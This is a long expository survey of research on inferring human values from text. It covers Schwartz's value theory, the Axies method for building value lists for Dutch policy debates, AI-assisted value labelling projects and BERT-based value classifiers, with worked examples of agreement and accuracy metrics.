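# Inferring human values from text and dialogue in specific situations

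## What it means to infer values from language

Value inference means finding out what matters to people from what they say and do. Psychologists use "value" to mean a broad aim, such as care, fairness or security, that a person treats as a reason for acting or judging. People seldom name these aims, so a reader or a computer program has to infer them from, for example, arguments about nursing homes or energy policy.

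In the spring of 2020, during a partial lockdown, researchers asked Dutch citizens which coronavirus restrictions the government should lift. Participants chose among policy options and could add a reason. One who wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again wrote, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, quotes this remark as an example of a reason that expresses values.

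The writer of the remark worries about people who are shut in, so "care" is a fair label. Their other values are less certain. The remark is literally a claim about causes of death, and someone who puts safety above everything could have written it if they believed that isolation kills more residents than the virus does. Someone who would accept more deaths so that residents could have company in their last months could also have written it, and chosen the word "killer" because it is persuasive. The writer doesn't mention freedom, which may or may not matter to them, and the remark doesn't show what they would put first in a dispute about schools or taxes.

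### Values, beliefs and preferences

Most work on the subject starts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which guide people through life. "Trans-situational" means that the same goal can matter in any situation, as honesty does at work, in sport, with family and with strangers. "Varying in importance" means that people hold many values at once and differ mainly in how they rank them. A person's ranking is their value priorities, which many computer science papers call "value preferences". A value profile is a list of values with a score or rank for each.

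Schwartz considers values to be beliefs closely tied to emotion. They are beliefs about what is worth wanting, whereas the claim that isolation kills more people than the virus is a belief about how things are, which mortality figures could in principle settle. Two people with identical values can therefore disagree about a policy because they disagree about the facts.

A preference, in the everyday sense, is for a particular thing, such as allowing visitors rather than banning them. Several values can support one preference, and one value can support opposite preferences. For example, care for the residents is a reason to let their families visit, but also a reason to ban visits so that the virus doesn't get in.

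### The Schwartz circle and the moral foundations

Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, here in the order in which they run around a circle:

| Value | Central goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
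| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
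| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

In Schwartz's circle of ten values, neighbouring values have similar motives and values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outer edge. Schwartz found evidence for this structure in samples from 67 countries. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the list had missed, and these fitted the existing ten values.

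The oppositions between values matter for predicting what a person will do. In an experiment that Schwartz describes, 90 participants in Israel divided money with an unnamed partner. Cooperating meant keeping slightly less than one could have so that the partner got the most. Among people who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 per cent cooperated. In every other combination, including high benevolence with high power, the rate was between 35 and 43 per cent. A reader who correctly spots benevolence in someone's writing therefore also needs to know how much that person cares about the opposing values to predict what they will do.

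Schwartz and colleagues later divided the ten values into 19 narrower ones on the same circle. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* describes how they split security into personal and societal security. They also split benevolence into caring and dependability, and universalism into concern, nature and tolerance.

Moral foundations theory, which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, is narrower. Its five foundations each pair a virtue with a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. The theory's proponents compare them to taste receptors, which combine to give the flavour of a dish. Researchers are still revising the list. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* includes liberty as a possible sixth foundation, and *Moral echoes* divides fairness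 into equality and proportionality.

The two schemes classify the same remark differently. Care is its own foundation, but Schwartz's scheme puts it under benevolence when it is for people one knows and under universalism when it is for everybody. The nursing-home remark could be either, depending on whether the writer had a parent in mind. Fairness is also a foundation, but in Schwartz's scheme it belongs to universalism, with equality and social justice. Security is one of Schwartz's ten values but has no foundation of its own. A plea for safety might count as care if it concerns harm or as authority if it concerns public order, or it might fit no foundation. The schemes differ partly because the foundations concern right and wrong, while many of Schwartz's values do not. A person who loves novelty may find a security-minded neighbour dull but hardly immoral, as *The importance of moral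 fit to expectations of academic and professional wellbeing* points out, whereas someone who prizes purity is likely to condemn those who violate it.

### Asking people, and why that seemed too little

The usual way to learn people's values is to ask them. Schwartz's main instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ. Respondents read short descriptions of a person, such as one who likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way (self-direction), or one who wants to be rich and own expensive things (power). For each portrait, they tick one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The score for a value is the average over its portraits. The original PVQ has 40 portraits, the version for the European Social Survey has 21, and the version for the 19 values, the PVQ-RR, has 57.

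Some people give high ratings throughout, so researchers usually correct for each respondent's average. Someone who rates security 6 and benevolence 5 ranks the two in the same order as someone who rates them 4 and 3. The short version is also fairly coarse. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews cross-country tests in which researchers could separate only seven values with it and had to merge some adjacent values on the circle.

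Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human interests, but instructions leave most of their conditions unstated. A person who asks for paperclips, for example, wants them only if nobody comes to harm. Liscio argues that developers cannot solve this by building one fixed set of priorities into a system, because that set would probably reflect a small and powerful group. Priorities also differ between people, and the same person's may change with the situation. The system would therefore have to learn from the people it deals with what their priorities are.

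In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) object that people often give incomplete and hypothetical answers to questionnaires that do not match their real behaviour, and that questionnaires do not tie a person's priorities to any particular decision. Liscio also cites work by Ryan Boyd and colleagues in which values drawn from free text, such as Facebook status messages, predicted everyday behaviour better than a Schwartz questionnaire did.

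This somewhat understates the value of questionnaires. Among 2,849 adults from the Rome region, PVQ scores for universalism correlated at −0.28 with a vote for the centre-right in 2001, and scores for security at 0.20, according to Schwartz. Income, education, age and the other background variables all had correlations below 0.08. The correlations for values are still modest and leave most of the variation in voting unexplained.

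Opinions expressed in free text can also be an unreliable guide to a person's values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter for the European Social Survey, Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer basic priorities from particular opinions, since several values may underlie any one of them. A person who names free speech as the country's most important goal is presumably tolerant, but could instead be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Researchers would have to gather opinions across many subjects and look for what stays constant, and Schwartz warns that they may find no consistent pattern.

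The chapter also includes an example of how much circumstances can change people's answers. A well-known four-item survey sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists", and one of its items is "fighting rising prices". When researchers replaced that item with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists rose substantially during high unemployment and fell substantially during high inflation. Schwartz considered this contamination and wanted to prevent it by avoiding items about specific situations. Liscio and colleagues want to measure the influence of circumstances, because an AI system or a government has to act in a specific situation.

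### From a list of values to a person's priorities

The 2023 framework of Liscio and colleagues starts from behaviour, meaning both the choices people make and the reasons they give for them. The first step, value identification, is to find which values matter in a given context, meaning the subject, the decision and the people involved. This produces a list of values, which may be a general one such as Schwartz's or one that people have drawn up for a single policy debate. The second step, value estimation, is to work out how each person ranks the values on the list. Liscio's thesis adds a step between the two, value detection (which the thesis calls "classification"), to identify which of the listed values each piece of text expresses.

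Suppose the list of values for the lockdown debate is care, safety and freedom. Detection labels the nursing-home remark as care. The same person gives five more reasons, and detection labels three as care, one as safety and one as freedom. A crude estimate that only counts labels would rank care first, with four, and leave safety and freedom tied at one each.

Mistakes in one step carry over into the next. If a person cares most about companionship but the list of values doesn't include it, the remark will be classified as care during detection, and the estimate will then overstate how much the person values care. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen called Amber whose inferred priorities look wrong. The mistake may be in the list, the interpretation of her words or the ranking based on that interpretation, and her software agent would ask questions to find out which. They doubt that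 a program could manage without such questions, because people are often unaware of their own priorities. Schwartz (2022) likewise holds in *Understanding values* that people are rarely conscious of their values when making everyday decisions, but notice them when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another.

The framework of Liscio and colleagues has one further step, aggregation, which combines many people's priorities into a collective ranking. This ranking can be close to the majority's priorities, or it can be chosen so that nobody's priorities are too far from it.

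### One order of priorities or several

Schwartz defines values as trans-situational, but he also writes that "values affect behavior only if they are activated", and that features of the situation activate them. A job offer may activate achievement, and a car accident may activate security. If values guide people only when activated, it is unclear how well a single profile of someone's values can predict their next decision.

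The two statements are compatible as long as the person's ranking of values stays the same. Someone who ranks self-direction above security and security above pleasure will act on self-direction when all three are at stake, and on security when only security and pleasure are, so their behaviour can change while their profile doesn't. It is harder to describe someone with a single profile when they rank the same two values in opposite orders in different situations.

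Such reversals are hard to establish because four things can vary with context: which values apply, what a value means there, how the person ranks the values, and which of them the person voices. A man who goes out whenever he likes in ordinary life but stays home in a pandemic may have moved safety above freedom, but there are other possible explanations. Going out may have involved no danger before, so safety did not apply and he never had to choose. Safety may have applied but meant getting home without being mugged, whereas now it means not infecting his mother. Or his ranking may be unchanged, and he talks about safety to an anxious sister and about freedom to his friends. His priorities have changed only if he once accepted a risk for the sake of going where he liked and now refuses a comparable one.

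Liscio and colleagues use the same two values to illustrate a change in ranking, in which a person might generally put freedom first but put safety first in a pandemic. This may well happen, but an observer who has only the man's movements, or only his posts, could not tell it from the other three. Differences in what people voice are easy to miss in text, which shows only what they voice. *Value Faces* (2026) calls them "demonstrated values", meaning the values that a particular relationship brings out.

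*Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and Bacher, 2019) directly tests Schwartz's assumption. Sociology students in Austria (52) and South Africa (61) filled in the ordinary PVQ, then a second one with their family in mind, and two weeks later a third with the university in mind. They seemed to hold one common set of values but ordered them somewhat differently depending on the setting. The groups were small, and some of the differences may be normal variation in how people answer the same questions three times.

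Priorities can also shift within one sitting. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on real dilemmas and complete the PVQ-RR after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed AI-written text. The prompt named no values and told the chatbots not to recommend anything. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to a chatbot moved 0.31 to 0.43 scale points toward values that serve personal interests. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active in one judgment. That distinction may preserve the idea of a stable profile, but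 the profile is less useful if the active priorities decide the case. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that PVQ profiles recover people's priorities in concrete situations only weakly.

### Kappa, F1 and rank correlation

Research on value inference uses three main measures. One is kappa, which measures how much annotators, the people who label texts with values, agree beyond what chance would give. Suppose two annotators read 20 sentences and mark whether each expresses care. Both say yes to 6 and no to 10, and they split on the other 4, two each way, so they agree on 80 per cent. Each says yes 40 per cent of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52 per cent. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A score of 1 means perfect agreement,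 and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance is larger when a value is rare. If both annotators say yes to one sentence and no to 17, and split on 2, one each way, raw agreement rises to 90 per cent, but chance agreement rises to 82 per cent and kappa falls to 0.44.

F1 measures how well a program's value labels match labels from people. Suppose 5 of the 20 sentences express care, and the program flags 4, of which 3 are right. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 3/4. Its recall, the share of care sentences that it found, is 3/5. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67. A program that flagged nothing would label 15 of the 20 sentences correctly but have an F1 of zero, which is why researchers prefer F1 to plain accuracy. F1 can be very low for some values. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) found that no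 method reached an F1 of 0.18 for humility in political texts. Programs detected some values, including hedonism and tradition, better when they also had the surrounding document, since a single sentence often gives an event or a stance without the motive.

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, such as a person's questionnaire profile and the same person's ranking for one decision. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse). The common version, Spearman's, is calculated from the sum of the squared differences in each value's rank. If one ordering is care, fairness, security, freedom and the other only swaps care and fairness, the sum is 2, and with four values the formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. If the other swaps care and freedom instead, the sum is 18 and the correlation is −0.8. Correlations between short lists should be interpreted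 cautiously, because a random shuffle of four values reaches 0.8 or higher one time in six.

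## Finding the values at stake in two Dutch policy debates

The lockdown survey of spring 2020 collected about 60,000 written reasons, but researchers had no list of the values in them. A second survey that spring asked residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands, how it should switch to renewable energy. It collected another 3,221 usable reasons, which researchers later also used to estimate individual residents' priorities. Schwartz's ten values could be applied to both debates, but a council could know that its residents put security above self-direction and still not know whether they would accept wind turbines on the horizon.

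In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues propose drawing up a separate list of values for each debate. They call these values context-specific, meaning that they apply in that context and are defined for it. Privacy, for example, applies to social media, where it can mean control over who collects and shares one's data, while physical health hardly applies there. In their method, Axies (Greek for "values"), a small group of people read opinions and name the values behind them, while a language model selects what they read next.

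### How Axies builds a list

The annotators can't read all 60,000 opinions in an afternoon, so Axies shows them a small sample that it tries to make as varied as possible. It first uses a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each opinion into a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If each list is treated as an arrow, the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

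Values get embeddings too. An annotator gives each value a name n and some keywords k₁ to kₘ. Axies adds up their embeddings and scales the sum to length one:

M(v) = [M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)] / ‖M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)‖

M(x) is the embedding of the text x, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. If the name is "mental health" and the keywords are "loneliness" and "stress", the value's vector points somewhere between the embeddings of all three. An opinion about lonely people is then close to the value even if it never mentions health.

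Axies uses these distances to choose which opinion an annotator reads next, through farthest-first selection. It scores each unread opinion by its distance to the nearest opinion that anyone in the group has seen or value that the annotator has named, whichever is closer. The annotator then gets the opinion with the highest score.

Here is how this works with five invented opinions and invented distances. An annotator starts with "My mother sits alone in her room all day" and adds the value "company", with the keywords "loneliness" and "visits". Four opinions are left:

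| Unread opinion | Score after the first opinion | Score after the second |
|---|---|---|
| "Grandma hasn't had a visitor in weeks" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "My café will be bankrupt by June" | 0.8 | (already read) |
| "Half the high street will close" | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "Let the kids play football again" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The café owner's opinion has the highest score, so it comes second. After reading it, the annotator adds the value "livelihood", with the keywords "bankruptcy" and "shops". The high-street opinion is 0.2 away from this new value, so its score drops from 0.7 to 0.2. The football opinion is far from both the café owner's opinion and "livelihood", so its score stays at 0.4 and it comes third. The annotator has now read three opinions on three different subjects, and the second opinion about a lonely relative will come later.

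The distances depend on subject and wording rather than values. "Grandma can decide for herself who visits" is about autonomy, but it would also get a low score in this example, so an annotator who stops early might never see it. Liscio and colleagues did not compare farthest-first selection with a random reading order, so it is unclear how much the method helps.

During this first phase, exploration, the annotators work alone. For each opinion, they add a value, change an existing one or do nothing, and they stop when several new opinions in a row have led to no changes. Sessions lasted 50 to 80 minutes. The annotators differed a lot in how finely they distinguished values. In the energy debate, one named 6 values and another in the same group named 19.

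In the second phase, consolidation, the group meets to combine its lists. Axies shows the two most similar values first, and the people who made them explain what they meant. The group then merges the two, rewords them to sharpen the difference, or leaves them unchanged. Finally, it writes a defining goal for each value to specify what holding that value means in this debate. It also checks each value against Schwartz's account of what values are, except for his claim that values hold across situations.

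The model only picks the next opinion and the next pair of values, and suggests five similar words as possible keywords when an annotator adds a value. People decide what values an opinion expresses, what to call them, which values are the same and when the list is finished.

### What the lists contained

Six researchers tried the method in two groups of three, and each group made a list of values for each debate. All six worked on topics related to values, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. Not all of them could read Dutch, so they worked from machine translations into English. According to the session records in Liscio's thesis, each list began with 32 to 40 values, which the groups consolidated into 9 to 14. Each list took roughly nine person-hours.

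Some entries, with a selection of their keywords and the defining goals in paraphrase:

| List | Value | Keywords | Defining goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, group 1 | Well-being | loneliness, depression, hope | Being content and free of worries |
| COVID-19, group 2 | Mental health | loneliness, stress, quality of life | Protecting one's emotional and psychological health |
| COVID-19, group 2 | Acceptance of misbehaviour | illegal, lying, abuse | Accepting that some people won't follow the measures |
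| Energy, group 1 | Landscape preservation | beauty, messy, inconspicuous | Leaving the landscape untouched |
| Energy, group 1 | Energy independence | own backyard, private, storage | Having one's own source of energy |
| Energy, group 2 | Inevitability | necessity, no choice, responsibility | Realising that action is needed even if one would prefer otherwise |

The nursing-home remark about loneliness would get different labels from these lists. Group 1's list had both "care" and "well-being", with "loneliness" as a keyword for "well-being". Group 2's list didn't include "care", so a reader using it would probably choose "mental health".

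Several entries are not values in Schwartz's sense. "Inevitability" is a belief about what has to happen. "Feasibility", on group 1's COVID-19 list, is a quality people want policies to have, and hardly an aim in life. A policy maker may well want to know that citizens care about feasible policies, but it is less clear what ranking inevitability above fairness would mean.

### The new lists against Schwartz's ten values

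To test whether the lists were specific to their debates, Liscio and colleagues had two policy experts rate all 57 values, 47 from the four new lists and 10 from Schwartz. The experts were graduate students who were familiar with both surveys but did not know which list each value came from. For each debate, they rated each value from 1 to 5 on how much knowing citizens' preferences about it would help them make a decision.

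The new lists did clearly better in the debates they were made for. The comparison uses Cliff's delta, which pairs every value in one list with every value in the other. Delta is the share of pairs in which the first list's value was rated higher, minus the share in which it was rated lower, so a delta of 1 means it was rated higher in every pair. Compared with Schwartz's values, the energy values had a delta of 0.92 in the energy debate, and the COVID-19 values had a delta of 0.66 in the COVID-19 debate. The second difference was smaller probably because the pandemic affected so many parts of life that general values were more relevant. In the energy debate, the experts found Schwartz's list about as useful as the COVID-19 list, with a delta of 0.07 between them.

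There were only two raters, and they agreed less on Schwartz's values than on the new ones. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.51 for Schwartz's values and 0.76 for the new values after discussion.

The remaining tests used 72 crowd workers, selected from 115 using attention checks. Each saw one list and one debate, and first rated how clear each value was. Schwartz's list, whose definitions have been revised over decades, scored highest, averaging 4.58 out of 5. The definitions in the other lists had been written in an afternoon. The COVID-19 lists averaged 4.47 and 4.34, which was not significantly different from Schwartz's, while the energy lists averaged 4.29 and 3.95, which was significantly lower. The least clear value was "distrust", which the group had defined as the view that governments and large companies should not solve citizens' problems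 for them.

The workers also rated how easy it was to tell two values on a list apart, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the lists. As one would expect, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle were hard to tell apart, with conformity and tradition scoring only 1.67 out of 5.

Liscio and colleagues then tested whether two groups working separately would find the same values. Three workers labelled each of 100 opinions per debate with the values on one list. The overlap between a value on group 1's list and one on group 2's is the number of opinions with both labels divided by the number with either. If 20 opinions get "economic prosperity", 18 get "economic security" and 15 get both, the overlap is 15/23, or 0.65. Every value on each list overlapped with at least one value on the other group's list.

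This standard is easy to meet, since a single shared opinion is enough. The lists do overlap considerably, and both COVID-19 lists include autonomy, safety, the economy, pleasure and equal treatment in some form. But the groups drew the boundaries between values differently, and the researchers did not test consistency statistically. All six annotators also had similar backgrounds, so groups whose backgrounds differed more might agree less.

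The same labels show how easy each list was to use. Workers found more values per opinion with the new lists. List length doesn't explain the result for COVID-19, where group 2's nine values received 172 labels and Schwartz's ten received 113 on the same 100 opinions. Workers also agreed more when using the new lists, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The figures in Liscio's appendix average about 0.18 for the new COVID-19 values and 0.06 for Schwartz's. For energy, the averages are about 0.19 and just under 0.10.

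Average agreement was low, and it varied widely between values. It reached 0.63 for both "economic security" and "landscape preservation", presumably because money and scenery are easy to spot in a text. Agreement on "autonomy" was no better than chance on either COVID-19 list, although it was among the most obvious values at stake in a lockdown. The new lists also had an advantage, because their makers had drawn them from the same collection of opinions.

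### What a separate list for each debate costs

A list of values made for one context is hard to use outside it. Suppose a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân ranks landscape preservation above energy independence in one survey and safety above autonomy in the other. The rankings share no values, so comparing them can't show whether the resident's priorities changed. A reversal would show only if the resident ranked the same two values in both surveys.

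Shared names don't solve this. "Fairness" appears on lists for both debates, but on group 1's COVID-19 list it means that measures should apply to everyone regardless of age or region, and on group 2's energy list it means a proper division of benefits and responsibilities. Someone could consistently rank the first near the top and the second near the bottom.

Researchers could try to translate both lists into Schwartz's terms, treating landscape preservation as a form of universalism (which includes nature) and autonomy as a form of self-direction. The crowd workers' labels only modestly support this. The new values generally overlapped little with Schwartz's, and conformity had no overlap with group 2's energy list. This may be because the two kinds of list capture different things, but workers agreed so little about Schwartz's values that overlap was likely to be low anyway.

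So the right list of values depends on its purpose. A council deciding where to put wind turbines needs to know about landscape preservation, but doesn't need a comparison with the pandemic. Someone who wants to know whether people have the same priorities in every context needs at least some general values.

Deciding what counts as one context also takes judgment. The COVID-19 lists describe what residents wrote, and Liscio and colleagues point out that healthcare providers might need a list of their own. Each list takes nine hours, so making separate lists for different groups soon becomes a lot of work.

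### Letting a model name the values

Later projects reduced this work by having a language model name the values. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) began with 31,000 short descriptions of situations that people had typed into an online demo of Delphi, a moral-judgment program. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which values, rights and duties were relevant to each one, and whether each supported the action, opposed it or could do either. If the action is lying to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it. The dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries, including about 4,200 different values.

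The researchers then used ValuePrism to train a smaller model, Kaleido, on four tasks: naming a value, judging whether it is relevant, judging which side it supports, and explaining why. For a new situation, their system has Kaleido produce 100 candidate values, then removes near-duplicates and those Kaleido rates as irrelevant. For driving at the road's maximum speed, it listed efficiency in favour and safety against. Crowd workers compared its lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations, and the three largest versions beat GPT-4 on accuracy, coverage and overall preference. Workers tended to prefer versions that listed more values, which may have helped Kaleido, but they liked its lists less when the relevance filter was removed.

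Unlike Axies, ValuePrism lists what might matter to somebody in a situation, without evidence that any particular person cares about it. An annotator could use the list to check for overlooked values, but the Dutch government could not have used it to learn which considerations its citizens had actually raised.

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, did start from what people wrote. They work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They removed the mostly factual ones, which left 308,210, and used a version of Claude to identify the values in each.

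The researchers counted values differently for Claude and for its users, so the two sets of figures should be kept separate. For Claude, they counted both the values it stated and those its answers implied, and found 3,307. For users, they counted only explicit statements, to protect people's privacy, and found 2,483. If a user planning a family reunion wrote that they wanted it to strengthen family bonds, "family bonds" counted. If they also mentioned that a campground was cheaper than a resort, the model was not supposed to infer that they wanted poorer relatives to be able to come. As a result, 54.9 per cent of conversations had no recorded value for the user, compared with 1.4 per cent for Claude. This difference is weak evidence of how much users care, since most people asking for help with a letter have no reason to state their values.

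Claude's values are also a poor substitute for the missing ones. When Claude supported what a user wanted, both expressed the same value in about a fifth of conversations. In the rest, Claude either expressed a different value or put the same one in different words. Even the values that users state explicitly depend on the task. The most common, "authenticity", came up most in marketing copy, fiction and job applications, where it may describe the text the user wanted more than how they want to live.

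Huang and colleagues partly address the problem of comparing contexts. They grouped Claude's 3,307 values by embedding similarity, had a model name each group, and repeated this to get 266, then 26, then 5 categories, correcting the names by hand. The lowest level separates "patient autonomy" from "team autonomy", and researchers can use the upper levels to compare medicine with office work.

A follow-up from July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, shows how much such simplification can lose. The researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 newer conversations. They then used patterns in which values occur together to reduce the 339 to four scales, such as warmth against rigour. Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigour in English and Russian. To separate this from what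 people asked for, the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. The four scales captured only 15 per cent of the remaining variation, as The Decoder notes. Some of the other 85 per cent is probably noise in the labels, but some must be the detail that a context-specific list is meant to keep.

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied a similar grouping method to people's own dilemmas. They took 5,728 posts from four advice forums on Reddit, each with two options, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o name the main value behind each option. For someone deciding between moving to a city and staying in a small town, it named "fulfilment" and "stability". They sorted the 2,288 values into four groups: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. These closely match Schwartz's four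 wider groups, although nobody had given the model his list. GPT-4o may well have learned his theory in training, which would make the match weaker evidence for it.

Different values came into conflict on different forums. On the career forum, the most common conflict was stability against growth. On the men's, women's and friendship forums, security most often conflicted with respect or connection. A list dominated by growth and advancement would therefore suit the career forum but miss much of what mattered on the others. These differences don't show that people's priorities change between work and friendship, because different people wrote the posts and a dilemma shows only which values compete.

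Chen and colleagues also had three language models choose between the options and counted how often each group of values won. Benevolence and connection won least often for all three models and lost overall to exploration and growth. The models gave no reasons, and the method allows only one value per option. A model that favoured staying in the small town would count as choosing stability even if the poster's elderly parents lived there.

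### How people checked the labels

All these projects had people check the model's labels, and the approval rates were high. The labelling test for Axies, in which people chose the labels themselves, gave a much less encouraging result:

| Work | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | Three crowd workers judged each entry in a tenth of ValuePrism | All three approved 91% of entries |
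| Huang and colleagues | Six reviewers checked labels for 80 conversations | They approved 98.8% for Claude's values and 93.8% for users' values |
| Chen and colleagues | Two of the authors checked 800 labels, with GPT-4o's reasons | Both approved 92% of labels |
| Liscio and colleagues | Three crowd workers per opinion chose labels from an Axies list | Kappa averaged about 0.19 |

The results are compatible because approving a label is much easier than choosing one. Most people who see "care" next to the nursing-home remark will accept it, and many would also have accepted "mental health" or "safety". An approval rate of 91 per cent therefore shows that most labels are defensible, but not that other readers would have come up with the same ones.

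The same applies to what the models missed. Sorensen and colleagues asked crowd workers to add any missing values, rights or duties, and the workers did so only 0.35 per cent of the time. GPT-4's lists may have been that complete, or the workers may have added little because they had already read about seven plausible entries for each situation and thinking of an eighth takes effort. A better test would have people write their own list before seeing the model's. Huang and colleagues did part of this by telling reviewers to think of the values they would have named and then check that the model had covered them. But they used a small sample of 80 conversations and didn't measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another.

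Chen and colleagues had two reviewers accept or reject GPT-4o's labels, and the reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.833. That looks far better than anything in the Axies study, but the reviewers were only answering a yes-or-no question. They came closer to independent labelling in a second check, where both sorted 458 of the values into the four broad groups and reached a kappa of 0.896. This shows that people can agree that "perseverance in love" belongs under benevolence and connection, but it doesn't test whether they would find perseverance in the original post.

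The results could also depend on who checks the labels. Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people from varied backgrounds and asked whether they agreed with the values listed for 100 situations. They found no significant differences between demographic groups, but this doesn't rule out small ones. None of the four projects asked the people who wrote the texts whether the labels were right.

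## Teaching classifiers to recognise values in arguments and tweets

Once researchers have a list of values, they have to find those values in far more text than people can read. Until a few years ago, they usually used a classifier, a program that learns from texts people have labelled and then labels new ones. Much of this work used two public collections. One contains arguments labelled with an extended version of Schwartz's values, and the other contains tweets on seven subjects, labelled with moral foundations. Because the tweets cover several subjects, researchers could test whether a classifier trained on one subject could recognise values in tweets on another.

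### 5,270 arguments and 54 values

In *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022) built the first dataset of arguments labelled with the values behind them. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise and a stance (for or against). Of the 5,270 arguments, 5,020 came from an IBM collection, for which crowd workers each wrote one argument for and one against a controversial proposal. The other 250 came from African editorials, a Chinese question-and-answer site and an Indian debating website.

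Under IBM's method, the same worker could argue both for and against austerity but couldn't have believed both, so the labels describe the values in an argument and are only weak evidence of its writer's own values.

Kiesel and colleagues based their list of values on Schwartz's refined theory and added nine values from three other surveys. The list has 54 specific values, such as "have good health" and "be polite", in 20 categories. The categories are Schwartz's 19 narrower values plus a new one, objectivity, for being logical and having an objective view.

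One of the arguments supports the conclusion "We should adopt an austerity regime" on the grounds that it "will help to reduce the deficit of the country". To label it, three annotators each imagined someone making this argument and answered 54 yes-or-no questions, one per value. One question was whether the person, if asked why that is good, might reply that it is good to have no debts. The instructions said that one to five values were typical. Annotators took an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds per argument. A statistical program then merged their answers, leaving this argument with the values "have no debts", "have a stable society" and "be responsible".

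Labelling an argument with a value also assigns it that value's category. "Have a stable society" belongs to societal security and "be responsible" to the dependability part of benevolence. "Have no debts" belongs to personal security, presumably because it referred to household debts in the survey it came from. The debts in this argument are a government's. The annotators' answer was reasonable, but anyone who sees only the category will think the speaker was worried about their own finances.

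Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49. Alpha is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so these annotators disagreed about half as often as expected by chance. The crowd workers who used the Axies lists for the Dutch policy debates agreed much less. Kiesel and colleagues had picked 27 reliable workers after a trial round, which must have improved agreement. Their annotators also had an easier question, because they only had to judge whether a justification was possible. All the annotators lived in the United States, including those who interpreted the Chinese and Indian arguments.

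### Training on the labels

Kiesel and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. They added a layer that produces one score z per value, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns each score into a probability. For each value, the training penalty is −ln p if the human annotators chose it and −ln(1 − p) if they didn't.

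Suppose that early in training the classifier gives the austerity argument a probability of 0.81 for societal security and 0.22 for personal security. The argument has both labels, so the penalties are 0.21 and 1.51. The training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the total penalty, and the personal security score influences the adjustment more because its penalty is larger. After 20 passes through the data, the classifier labels new arguments with every value whose probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

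The researchers trained their classifiers on US arguments about 60 conclusions and tested them on arguments about 7 others, so merely memorising an association between austerity and debt would not help a classifier in the test.

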